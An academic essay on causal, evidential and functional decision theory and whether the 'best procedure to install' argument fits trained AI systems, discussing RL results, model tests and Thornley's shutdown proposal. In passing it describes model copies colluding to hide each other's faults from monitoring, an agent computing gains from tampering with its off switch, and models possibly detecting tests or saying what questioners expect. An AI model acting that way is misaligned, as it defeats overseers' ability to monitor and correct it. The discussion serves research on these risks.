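Defenders of the priority claim have a better reply, which is that the installer can ignore the dispute between the theories if they all imply the same choice for her, as they often do. Yudkowsky and Soares say that followers of CDT, EDT and FDT would all welcome the news that a daughter follows FDT. A CDT agent would also bind herself to one-boxing before the prediction, and Schwarz, who rejects FDT, calls it uncontroversial that anyone who can commit then should. Similarly, Soares and Fallenstein note that under CDT an agent who has received a blackmail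 demand should pay, but anyone building an agent for such a situation should build one that refuses.

Yudkowsky and Soares observe that the three theories' formulas assign the same value to an act if the act causes everything correlated with it, apart from the output of the agent's own decision function. The engineer's act is shipping a program. If her choice is correlated only with its own effects, she can calculate the value of each program without knowing which theory is right.

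The installer still needs to know which situations the program will face. Schwarz illustrates this with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. An agent can again take only the opaque box or both boxes, but this time a demon has tried to find out what the agent would do in Newcomb's original problem. The demon put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the agent would take both boxes there, and nothing if the agent would take one. Everyone takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, so an agent committed to one-boxing in the original problem gets $1,000 and a committed two-boxer gets $1,001,000.

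If neither the predictor nor the demon ever errs, a commitment to one-boxing gains $999,000 each time the agent meets Newcomb's problem and loses $1,000,000 each time she meets the Revenge. It is worth installing only if she meets the original problem at least slightly more often. A commenter under Schwarz's post argued that she will, because people constantly give trust and power to those they judge trustworthy, while demons who punish trustworthiness are rare. Schwarz answered that real people also care about integrity, reputation and each other, so their dealings may not have the payoffs of Newcomb's problem. They disagree about what the world is like, which does not affect the reply from agreement, because a CDT engineer and an FDT engineer who expected the same mixture of problems would install the same commitment.

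### When the predictor studied the engineers

The agreement ends if the engineer's choice is correlated with something it doesn't cause. Suppose a company is about to ship a program that will face the opaque Newcomb's problem. The engineers can ship a program that takes one box or one that takes both, and they want it to collect as much money as possible. The predictor is right 99% of the time.

In one version, which we can call the program scan, the predictor reads the program's code after the engineers have shipped it and then fills the boxes. Shipping a one-boxer is worth $990,000 and shipping a two-boxer is worth $11,000. Every theory gives these figures, because the shipped code causes the forecast.

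In the other version, the staff study, the predictor studies the engineers instead of the program. Last month she forecast which program they would ship, and she filled box B or left it empty accordingly. The engineers know this and have not yet chosen. A CDT engineer reasons that nothing she ships can change what is in box B, so she ships the two-boxer for the extra $1,000. An EDT engineer treats her choice as evidence about the forecast, gets the same figures as in the program scan, and ships the one-boxer.

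An FDT engineer needs to know how the predictor made the forecast. If the predictor modelled the engineers' reasoning, she supposes that her decision function returns "ship a one-boxer", infers that the model very likely returned the same, and agrees with EDT. But the predictor may only have tested the engineers for a gene that is common among people who ship one-boxers, and the engineers can't find out whether they carry it. In that case, no output of her decision function would change the forecast, so she agrees with CDT.

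| | Program scan | Staff study, reasoning modelled | Staff study, gene only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT engineer ships | one-boxer | two-boxer | two-boxer |
| EDT engineer ships | one-boxer | one-boxer | one-boxer |
| FDT engineer ships | one-boxer | one-boxer | two-boxer |

Arbital's *Son of CDT*, an article on a website that explains theories like FDT, draws a similar distinction. When a CDT agent writes the code for a successor, it matters whether the predictor examined the successor or the agent who wrote it.

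In the staff study, the engineers face Newcomb's problem themselves, and shipping a one-boxer is their way of taking one box. Telling them to ask what is best to install doesn't help, because they are already asking that. An engineer who thinks an agent at the boxes should take both has the same reasons to ship a two-boxer as she would have to take both boxes, and an engineer who favors one-boxing has the same reasons to reject her argument in both cases.

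The question can be moved back a step to the company's head of recruitment, who chose the engineers before the predictor studied them. On all three theories, she should have hired people who ship one-boxers. But the predictor might have studied her as well, in which case she would face Newcomb's problem too. Even if nobody studied her, the engineers still have to choose now. Whom she should have hired settles their choice only if they should act as the best installer would have wanted, which is the transfer step applied to the engineers instead of the agent.

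A builder who never expects a predictor to study her can disregard the staff study, and the urgency claim can still hold. But the theories' agreement in the program scan can't show which of them is right about Newcomb's problem. They agree in that case because the engineers are choosing among ordinary causes and effects. When the engineers' own choice has the structure of Newcomb's problem, the theories disagree again.

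### What a CDT agent would turn itself into

An agent that can rewrite its own code seems to be both installer and deliberating agent, since it installs a decision procedure and then faces the results. Its builders might hope that it would find the right procedure by itself, whatever theory they started it with. Soares and Fallenstein consider this possibility because it would save the builders much of the work.

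Soares and Fallenstein return to the prisoner's dilemma between an agent and its copy, in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1. Suppose a CDT agent can rewrite itself before it is copied. If it leaves itself unchanged, both copies will defect, but if it turns itself into a cooperator, both will cooperate. Rewriting itself causes the better result, so CDT recommends it. They generalise from this that a CDT agent about to face a problem where CDT does badly should stop using CDT.

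Now suppose the agent misses that chance to rewrite itself, and each copy gets another after the copying but before the game. Under CDT, each copy holds the other's choice fixed, so it expects to get 1 more by defecting than by turning itself into a cooperator, and it doesn't rewrite itself. The copies are identical, so if one rewrites itself the other will too, but this doesn't count under CDT because neither rewriting causes the other.

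The agent has the same preferences and could adopt the same programs before and after the copying. Only the timing differs, but rewriting itself is an act, and what that act can cause depends on when the agent performs it. To decide whether to rewrite itself after the copying, the agent needs to know whether to hold the other copy's choice fixed, and CDT and FDT disagree about that.

Soares and Fallenstein also work out that a CDT agent able to adopt any procedure at time t would adopt one that always chooses whatever would have been best by causal reasoning from time t. This successor does well in every Newcomb-like problem that begins after t, but badly in those that began earlier. Arbital calls it Son of CDT and says it gives "magical significance" to the moment its parent wrote it. In the illustration, it would take one box if the predictor had scanned it, but both boxes if she had studied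 only its parent.

A case called Retro Blackmail shows how much this can cost. A researcher has a copy of a wealthy AI agent's original source code and can use it to predict the agent perfectly. He can release a virus that will cost him and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. After he has taken the code, but before he decides whether to release the virus, the agent has a chance to patch itself so that it can never pay. The researcher knows about this chance and uses the original code to predict whether the agent will take it.

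| | Researcher's model adopts the patch | Researcher's model declines the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Agent adopts the patch | no virus, loses nothing | virus, loses $150 million |
| Agent declines the patch | no virus, loses nothing | virus, pays $100 million |

A CDT agent compares the rows within each column, because its decision has no effect on a model that the researcher runs from the old code. The patch helps in neither column and costs $50 million in one, so the agent declines it. The model declines too, and the agent pays $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that an agent certain that the model would decline might pay $49 million to avoid being patched. They think the agent should adopt the patch, because a perfect prediction leaves only the top left and bottom right cells to compare.

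A CDT agent would decline the patch even if offered it before the researcher took the code, because the researcher works from the original version, which the agent can no longer change. Any successor the agent wrote for itself would decline it too. The agent's first programmer could have built in the refusal that the patch would add, and even a causal decision theorist would have advised her to. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that builders can't leave an agent to correct its own decision theory. This is a good argument for the urgency claim, but it also makes the builders' work depend on the deliberating agent's question, because they have to know which way of evaluating acts is satisfactory before they install one.

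An installer naturally compares whole policies, as UDT does. But in the same paper, Soares and Fallenstein point out that a version of CDT that compares policies would refuse ordinary blackmail and still pay in Retro Blackmail. To refuse there too, an agent must also accept that identical algorithms give identical outputs and take this into account when evaluating its options. A two-boxer can take up the installer's point of view without accepting this idea about what depends on a choice.

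### A theory that recommends itself

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the correct decision theory to endorse its own use, and they count it against CDT that it advises agents to abandon it. By contrast, they argue, an FDT agent who has received a blackmail letter wouldn't want to switch to CDT just long enough to pay, because she supposes that if FDT allowed this switch, blackmailers would have foreseen it and she would receive more letters. They conclude that FDT is, "so far as we know, reflectively stable in fair problems".

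Yudkowsky and Soares report only that they have found no exception among fair problems. An FDT agent who learned that someone was about to fine all FDT agents would have reason to rewrite herself first, just as a CDT agent would before meeting Newcomb's predictor. So both theories sometimes recommend their own replacement. Yudkowsky and Soares treat this as a flaw only in CDT because they think the predictor is fair and the fine isn't, so anyone who disputes their account of fairness can also dispute this argument.

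A theory that always endorsed itself might still be wrong, because it would be judged by its own standard. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a rule of choosing whichever act comes first in the alphabet. An agent who follows this rule and has to choose between "keep my rule" and "rewrite my rule" will keep it. Self-endorsement is therefore at most a necessary condition for a correct theory.

Causal decision theorists can deny that rationality requires an agent's earlier and later choices to agree. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* uses a version of Newcomb's problem to make this position look awkward. (Logical decision theories are the family that includes FDT.) At 7:00, a CDT agent who expects the predictor to make its prediction at 7:30 might pay $100 for an assistant to stand by and threaten to shoot her unless she leaves the $1,000 behind. At 8:00,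 if someone unexpectedly offers to send the assistant away for another $100, she accepts, even if she thinks the predictor foresaw this and left box B empty. She then takes both boxes. If box B is indeed empty, she ends up with $800, when she could have had $1,000 by not hiring the assistant.

The agent can explain both payments. At 7 o'clock the assistant's presence could affect what the predictor put in the box, and at 8 o'clock it can't. Her case differs from that of a householder who pays to board up the windows before a storm and pays again to have the boards removed. The householder wants the boards down after the storm all along, whereas the agent at 7 o'clock wants the assistant to stay. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the causal decision theorists Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept this conflict between what the agent wants at the two times and hold that it can be rational.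 Both sides already agree that the agent would have bound herself if she could, so pointing this out can't settle the matter.

A defender of FDT may also try to unite the roles by holding that every deliberating agent is an installer. Arbital applies this to Joyce's Rachel, who takes the $1,000 because she thinks it is too late to change her type. On this view, Rachel's algorithm is computing its answer as she deliberates, so she is deciding right then which type to be, even though her type was already settled on Friday. Arbital borrows an example from Gary Drescher, who observes that by raising your hand today you control a truth about the universe a billion years ago, namely that it was in a state that would lead you to raise your hand.

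Rachel can accept Drescher's example and still ask whether she should weigh her options by supposing a different past, one in which her bank balance was different. According to Arbital, she should vary everything that depends on her algorithm's output, including the psychologist's forecast. This is FDT's answer to the deliberating agent's question. If deciding what to do already counts as installing a type, the installer's question is not separate from the deliberating agent's, so it cannot provide independent support for that answer.

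### What counts as performing better

In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argue that "winning" or "good performance" gives very little guidance about which norms of rationality to adopt. They restate their main claim in a comment under the post, saying that one can't choose a decision theory just by asking which performs best, because the question at issue is what it means to perform better under uncertainty.

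If many companies went through the staff study, those that shipped one-boxers would be far richer on average. But among companies with the same amount in box B, those that shipped two-boxers would be $1,000 ahead. An engineer who wants to ship whatever performs best has to decide which comparison measures performance. CDT and EDT give her different answers, so she can't use measured performance to choose between them.

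*Winning isn't enough* considers several ways to make "winning" precise, and two of them might appeal to this engineer. The first is to do whatever has worked well in the past. In all the records, companies with one-boxers got rich. But Clifton and DiGiovanni argue that a good record is a reason to continue only if we think the cause of the earlier successes is also present now. A CDT engineer thinks that the earlier companies got rich because their boxes were full and that her choice won't fill hers, and the record doesn't show whether she is right.

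She might instead refuse to take any sequence of actions that she is certain is worse than an alternative. The agent who hired the assistant and then sent him away seems to have broken this rule, since she would have been $200 better off doing neither. But she wasn't certain of the loss at 7 o'clock, because she didn't expect the later offer. Clifton and DiGiovanni also mention what the philosopher Brian Hedden calls time-slice rationality, the view that a person at two different times is two different decision-makers. On this view, the agent at 8 o'clock arguably need not avoid what would be a sure loss from the standpoint of 7 o'clock. If the earlier agent can bind the later one, she should, but then the later one isn't making a decision.

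Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that we also need principles that we accept because we find them compelling on reflection, and not because following them leads to good outcomes. Most of their examples concern belief, such as the preference for simpler hypotheses. For the engineer, one such principle would be to hold fixed whatever her act doesn't cause. Another would be never to suppose that two runs of the same algorithm give different outputs. She would count her winnings in the staff study differently depending on which principle she accepted.

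One reader complained that the post argues against nobody in particular. Another identified its target as the writings of Yudkowsky and Soares, whose language strongly implies that one theory is better simply because it wins more. Results are some evidence of a theory's merit, since a theory whose followers did badly on every comparison would be hard to defend. But in Newcomb's problem, one of the two comparisons favours CDT.

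A third commenter defended winning without counting money across all the possibilities. This commenter argued that only the real possibilities matter, and that an agent's overall behaviour influences which situations arise. An option that looks better within a situation may therefore be one that would have prevented it. This explains well why an installer who acts before the forecast prefers a one-boxer. But the possibility is already real for an agent who sees the million in a transparent box, or for an engineer whose box the predictor filled last month. To apply the commenter's test, they would first have to decide whether to reason as though it might not be real.

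## How far the making of AI systems fits the installer's picture

The engineers in the staff study choose between two finished programs. The developers of a large language model, a system that learns to produce text from an enormous number of examples, don't have that choice. They train the model and then have to test it to find out how it behaves towards predictors or copies of itself.

The installer's picture assumes that somebody selects the agent's decision procedure, that she selects it to serve the agent's own goals, and that the agent then follows a recognisable theory such as CDT or FDT. The philosophers stipulate all three in their examples.

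### Dispositions that nobody wrote in

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one language model, includes a test of decision-theoretic reasoning. The test draws its questions from a dataset that Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published in 2024. Some questions measure a model's understanding by asking what CDT or EDT would recommend in a given case. Others measure its attitude by describing a case in which the two theories disagree and asking what the agent should do. Oesterheld and colleagues found that models with a better understanding of the theories gave EDT's answer more often, and Anthropic found the same in its recent models. Understanding and agreement with EDT also rose when a model did more computation before answering.

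A programmer who had written the decision rule by hand would know which theory it followed without using a questionnaire. The effect of computation also fits the installer's picture poorly, because customers can choose how much computation a model uses for an answer. A customer who changes that setting may change how the model decides without installing anything.

A model's training usually includes reinforcement learning, in which the system tries out acts and those that are well rewarded become more frequent. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues worked out what simple learners of this kind do when others predict their acts. Their first example is driverless cars. Suppose that in a trial a car drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, at random. Other drivers can't tell which day it is and treat the car the same, so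 the trial shows only the advantages of careful driving. But once careful cars are common and people know about them, drivers start cutting them off, as some already do to timid driverless cars. The outcome then depends on the car's policy as well as on what it does that day.

Their version of Newcomb's problem works in the same way. The learner plays repeatedly. If its current policy is to take one box with probability p, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p. In units of reward, taking one box pays 10p on average and taking both pays 10p + 5. Two-boxing is therefore better by 5 whatever the policy is. But the average reward of the policy as a whole is

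p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p,

which is 10 for a learner that always takes one box and 5 for a learner that always takes both.

Bell and colleagues studied learners that estimate how much reward each act brings and come to choose the act with the highest estimate. They proved that if such a learner keeps trying every act and settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that each act it selects is the best one available given that the agent has that policy. In this problem only two-boxing is ratifiable, so the learner can't settle on the policy that would earn it twice as much. It behaves like a CDT agent although nobody programmed it to use CDT. The proof doesn't cover a learner that stops experimenting early, which may go on taking one box because it never finds out that taking both pays more.

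Training doesn't always lead to a worse policy. Bell and colleagues also simulated a version of the earlier case in which Death waits in Damascus or Aleppo. Avoiding Death pays 10, and meeting him pays 0 in Damascus and 5 in Aleppo. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3. Learners that reduced their randomness slowly enough reliably found this policy over at least 20,000 runs at each setting. In some other problems, the learners can't settle on any policy.

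These are very simple learners, and developers generally train language models by other methods, which Bell and colleagues left for later work. In *Reward-seekers will probably behave according to causal decision theory* (2026), Alex Mallen makes a related argument about models that aim at reward. When two players meet in a prisoner's dilemma during training, one is no more likely to cooperate in the rounds where the other happens to cooperate. Cooperating therefore brings no extra reward, and training reinforces defection.

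An experiment on Kimi, a language model from Moonshot AI, fits this argument. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that the model favoured CDT more after reinforcement learning on games against a copy of itself. In these games, each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. The post describes grading each attempt by the average number of points it would earn against the others in its group.

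Suppose six of eleven attempts cooperate. Each cooperator faces five cooperators and five defectors and averages 0. Each defector faces six cooperators and four defectors and averages 1.2. Defectors score higher whatever the mixture, so training that rewards higher scores pushes the group towards universal defection, where each attempt gets 0 instead of the 1 it would have got if all eleven had cooperated.

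A developer could instead score each attempt as though its opponent had done exactly the same. Cooperators would then get 1 and defectors 0, and training would favour cooperation. Bell and colleagues similarly point out that when a learner assigns values to whole policies instead of single acts, researchers usually find that it converges on the policy with the highest evidential expected utility. So developers do affect how a system decides, but they do it by choosing a grading scheme, and they may choose it without thinking about decision theory.

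### Written guidance

Developers also influence their models by writing down how the models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution*, written for its mainline, general-access models, contains advice that sounds updateless. Because many people with different intentions send Claude messages, its decisions about how to respond resemble policies more than individual choices. Claude can therefore consider which response would be best across everyone who might plausibly send a given message. Some tasks may be so dangerous that it should refuse even if only one sender in a thousand, or in a million, could use the answer to harm others.

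Suppose that 1,000 people send the same request. An answer is worth 1 to each of 999 people, and the last would use it to do harm of 5,000. Answering them all has a total value of 999 − 5,000 = −4,001, so the better policy is to refuse. But a model that considers only the message in front of it, and doesn't know who sent it, calculates

0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 5,000 = −4.001

and refuses as well. A CDT agent could follow this advice without giving up CDT.

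An FDT agent facing the full transparent box has to give weight to a possibility that she can see is not actual. Claude doesn't have to do this to follow its guidance, because it doesn't know which of the possible senders it is dealing with. If the conversation showed that the sender was harmless, the group of people who might plausibly have sent it would change, and the best policy for the new group could be to answer. The guidance is a good way to think about a repeated choice under uncertainty, but it doesn't require Claude to act on beliefs it no longer holds, so it doesn't support either choice in the transparent box problem.

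Writing such advice does not install a procedure either. *Claude’s new constitution*, Anthropic's post introducing the document, calls it a crucial part of training that directly shapes the model's behaviour, but warns that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere to the constitution's ideals". Anthropic expects that explaining its reasons will make good values more likely to develop. Its position is closer to that of the father who brings up his son to keep promises than to that of a programmer who writes a decision rule.

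### Whose goals the procedure serves

The transfer step starts from the procedure that is best by the agent's own standards. A developer usually has other standards, such as what is good for her customers or safe for the public, so she may want an agent that does worse by its own standards.

Anthropic mentions a case of this kind when it explains why it tests models for decision theory. Models inclined towards EDT might cooperate with copies of themselves without communicating. This could make it easier for other agents to cooperate with them, but also harder to use one copy to monitor another. Suppose two copies check each other's work, and each can either report the other's faults or keep quiet. By their own standards, they are in the earlier prisoner's dilemma with a copy, where keeping quiet counts as cooperating and reporting as defecting. By those standards, the best procedure to install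 is one that keeps quiet, as FDT recommends. Their developer wants the faults reported, so she would do better to install CDT.

Her preference is no argument that CDT is the correct theory of rational choice. So the claim that a procedure is the best one to install isn't evidence about rationality either, until someone specifies whose goals it is best for. People who make AI systems seldom ask the version of the installer's question that the transfer step requires.

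The philosopher Elliott Thornley keeps the designer's purposes separate from rationality in what he calls constructive decision theory, which uses ideas from decision theory to design and train artificial agents. He applies it to the shutdown problem, which is how to ensure that an agent able to resist being switched off never does so. He proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories (possible lives of the agent) of the same length. Such an agent might prefer earning its user more money in a week to earning less in a week, but it would have no preference between any life that lasts a day and any that lasts a week. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so lacking a preference between two options means choosing between them at random.

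Together with some further conditions, this implies that the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. It acts roughly as if it were certain that it couldn't affect its chance of being shut down. Suppose that it earns $1,000 if it runs for a day and $10,000 if it runs for a week, and that it has a 10% chance of running for the week. By spending $10 to interfere with the off switch, it could raise that chance to 90%. An agent that simply maximised expected earnings would compare

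leaving the switch alone: 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $10,000 = $1,900

interfering: 0.1 × $990 + 0.9 × $9,990 = $9,090

and interfere. Thornley's agent sees only that interfering leaves it $10 poorer after a day and $10 poorer after a week, so it leaves the switch alone.

The agent has no preferences about how long it runs, so it isn't acting against its own preferences here. Like Schwarz with his vengeful agent, Thornley changes what the agent wants. But he also considers whether such preferences are rational. Agents with gaps in their preferences can fall into money pumps, series of trades after which they have paid for something they could have had for free. They can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it, which some philosophers regard as irrational. Thornley answers that whether sticking to the plan is irrational matters little for his purpose, as long as designers can train agents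 to do it.

Thornley and his co-authors tested a training method on simple reinforcement learning agents, with good results. They gave an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length and prevented it from remembering which lengths it had chosen. This is an answer to an installer's question, and a useful one if the method also works for more capable systems. He doesn't infer from it that gaps in one's preferences are rational, and his proposal doesn't depend on that claim.

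### What models say and what they choose

A trained model might follow a decision theory even if its developers didn't choose one. Anthropic found 102 answers in which Mythos 5 explicitly worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always gave their answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT and not EDT, and it gave FDT's answer in 10. By the model's own account of the theories, its answers matched FDT in 100 cases, EDT in 92 and CDT in 10. Anthropic suggests that the apparent trend towards EDT may really be a trend towards FDT.

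It also gives reasons for caution. No expert had labelled what FDT recommends in each question, and the model may have detected that it was being tested. In a published excerpt on XOR blackmail, Mythos 5 identifies the problem, cites Yudkowsky and Soares's argument for refusing to pay, and notes that the expected answer is no. Such an answer may show only that the model was trained on the literature and can infer what the questioner expects.

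The dataset can't easily distinguish FDT from EDT, because the two agree on nearly all of its questions. Emery Cooper, who works on the dataset, went through the 17 questions on which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, departed from EDT's answer, leaving out questions that also test something else. Cooper thinks FDT and EDT agree on 13 of them, so a hidden preference for FDT can't explain those departures. One of the 13 resembles the case of a gene that causes both smoking and cancer. Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of not smoking, although Cooper thinks both theories, properly applied, recommend smoking. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of the model's system card, reports that the model says no when asked directly whether it endorses EDT. Its answers to the dataset fit EDT better than its description of itself does, but they don't fit any of the theories exactly.

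These are answers to questions about choices, but Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine language models play a prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and recorded ten choices at each level. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected nearly every time.

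| Model | Choices as the reported similarity rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | always defect at 0%, always cooperate once similarity reaches a level between 60% and 80% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | always defects, even at 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | cooperates most often at 80%, in seven choices out of ten, and then less, falling to none |
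| GPT-4o | mixes both acts at every level, cooperating slightly more as similarity rises |

GPT 5.4 mini chooses as a CDT agent would, and its written reasoning tends to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whose choice it can't affect. The six models in the top row seem to follow EDT, or perhaps FDT. But the score at which a model switches to cooperating depends on how it interprets the score. With the earlier payoffs, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Let q be the score, written as a probability. A model might assume that the other player makes the same choice as it does with probability q and otherwise makes the opposite choice. Cooperating is then worth 2q and defecting is worth q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q, so the model should cooperate if q is above 75%. Or it might assume that the other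 player copies it with probability q and otherwise defects. Cooperating is still worth 2q, but defecting is worth 1, so the model should cooperate if q is above 50%. Kundu and colleagues found the second assumption more often in the models' reasoning, and the first in a few cases. Two models that follow the same theory could therefore choose differently at a score of 60%.

Kundu and colleagues also propose a description that doesn't require choosing between the theories. An agent that considers changing its strategy expects a similar player to make the same change with probability b, and otherwise to keep its current strategy. If b is 0, this is ordinary game theory, in which each player assumes that the others won't change their strategies. If b is 1, each player treats the others as exact copies. With the payoffs above, mutual cooperation is stable when b is at least 0.5. The models' choices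 fit this description better when they reasoned for longer, which is some evidence that it captures part of what they are doing.

Other results don't fit any theory of choice. Some models cooperated significantly less when the researchers described how different the players were instead of how similar. Three models cooperated in some games after learning only that a similarity score existed but wasn't available. Gemini and Claude also responded to scores that were random noise. CDT, EDT and FDT each base an agent's choice on her beliefs and utilities, so an agent whose choice changes with the wording isn't consistently following any of them.

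The models' stated reasons match their choices fairly well in these games. Kundu and colleagues had another language model check the written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Individual gain was important at every level of similarity, while concern for the players' total welfare was mostly absent. The argument that similar players will choose alike became more common as similarity rose, peaking at 96% of cases. The cooperating models seem to have expected to gain from cooperating.

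But this agreement may not carry over to situations where reward depends on what the model says as well as on what it chooses. Mallen points out that a model trained to seek reward could defect as CDT recommends and still endorse EDT in a philosophical discussion, if it expected a reward for endorsing it. That would reconcile his prediction with the trend towards EDT in Anthropic's questionnaire. However, the experiment with Kimi suggests that a model's choices and its stated views are connected, since training on the game made the model more favourable to CDT. A developer who wants to know how her system will treat its copies would be wise to observe its choices in the game as well as ask for its views.

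An agent's behavior may also reflect a decision theory other than its own. Oesterheld (2019) studied agents whose goal is to get the highest score from an overseer. If the overseer bases the score on the expected utility of the agent's act, the agent's behavior may fit either the overseer's decision theory or its own, depending on the situation. Suppose an overseer who follows EDT can't see into box B and scores each act by her own calculation of its expected utility. She gives one-boxing the higher score, so even a CDT agent that wants that score will take one box, because doing so causes her to award it. Someone who watched the agent choose, without knowing about the overseer, would conclude that it followed EDT.

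### The priority claim when installing means training

If developers influence a system through training and never install a theory in it, the further-question claim still holds, but the question becomes which grading scheme, examples and written guidance would lead to the best conduct. The answer is unlikely to be a decision theory. It may be that developers should score the system's attempts in a prisoner's dilemma against exact copies of itself, or that they shouldn't if the copies are supposed to monitor one another.

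The urgency claim also holds, and the experiments support it better than Newcomb's boxes do. A grading scheme that looks harmless can teach a system to defect against its own copies, and models already on the market differ widely in how they treat a player they believe to be similar. Developers' options for addressing this depend on how well they can predict the effects of training. There are theorems about those effects for the learners that Bell and colleagues studied, but developers of large language models rely mainly on tests after training.

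Training creates a new difficulty for the explanation claim. Suppose two agents face the same opaque box with the same beliefs and goals. A programmer wrote the first agent's procedure by hand and could have written any procedure, so the best one she could install takes one box. The second agent learned its procedure by the method that Bell and colleagues studied, which can settle only on taking both boxes. If an act is rational because it comes from the best procedure the agent's makers could have given it, then one-boxing is rational for the first agent and two-boxing for the second. It is hard to believe that the rational choice depends on which engineering method was available.

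A defender can answer that the best procedure means the best one conceivable, even if nobody could produce it by training. This avoids the difficulty, but the procedure is then an ideal that nobody installs, and facts about how people make AI systems no longer support it.

The replacement claim fits trained systems worst of all. It was easiest to believe of a machine that carries out a rule someone else chose. Mythos 5 compares what several theories recommend before it answers, and nobody has settled in advance which of them it will follow. Anthropic's guidance likewise suggests a question for Claude to ask itself when a message arrives. The guidance is supposed to work by giving the model reasons for one response over another, and those reasons bear on the deliberating agent's question. This holds even if, as a defender of the claim could argue, the guidance is another tool for producing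 the outputs developers want.
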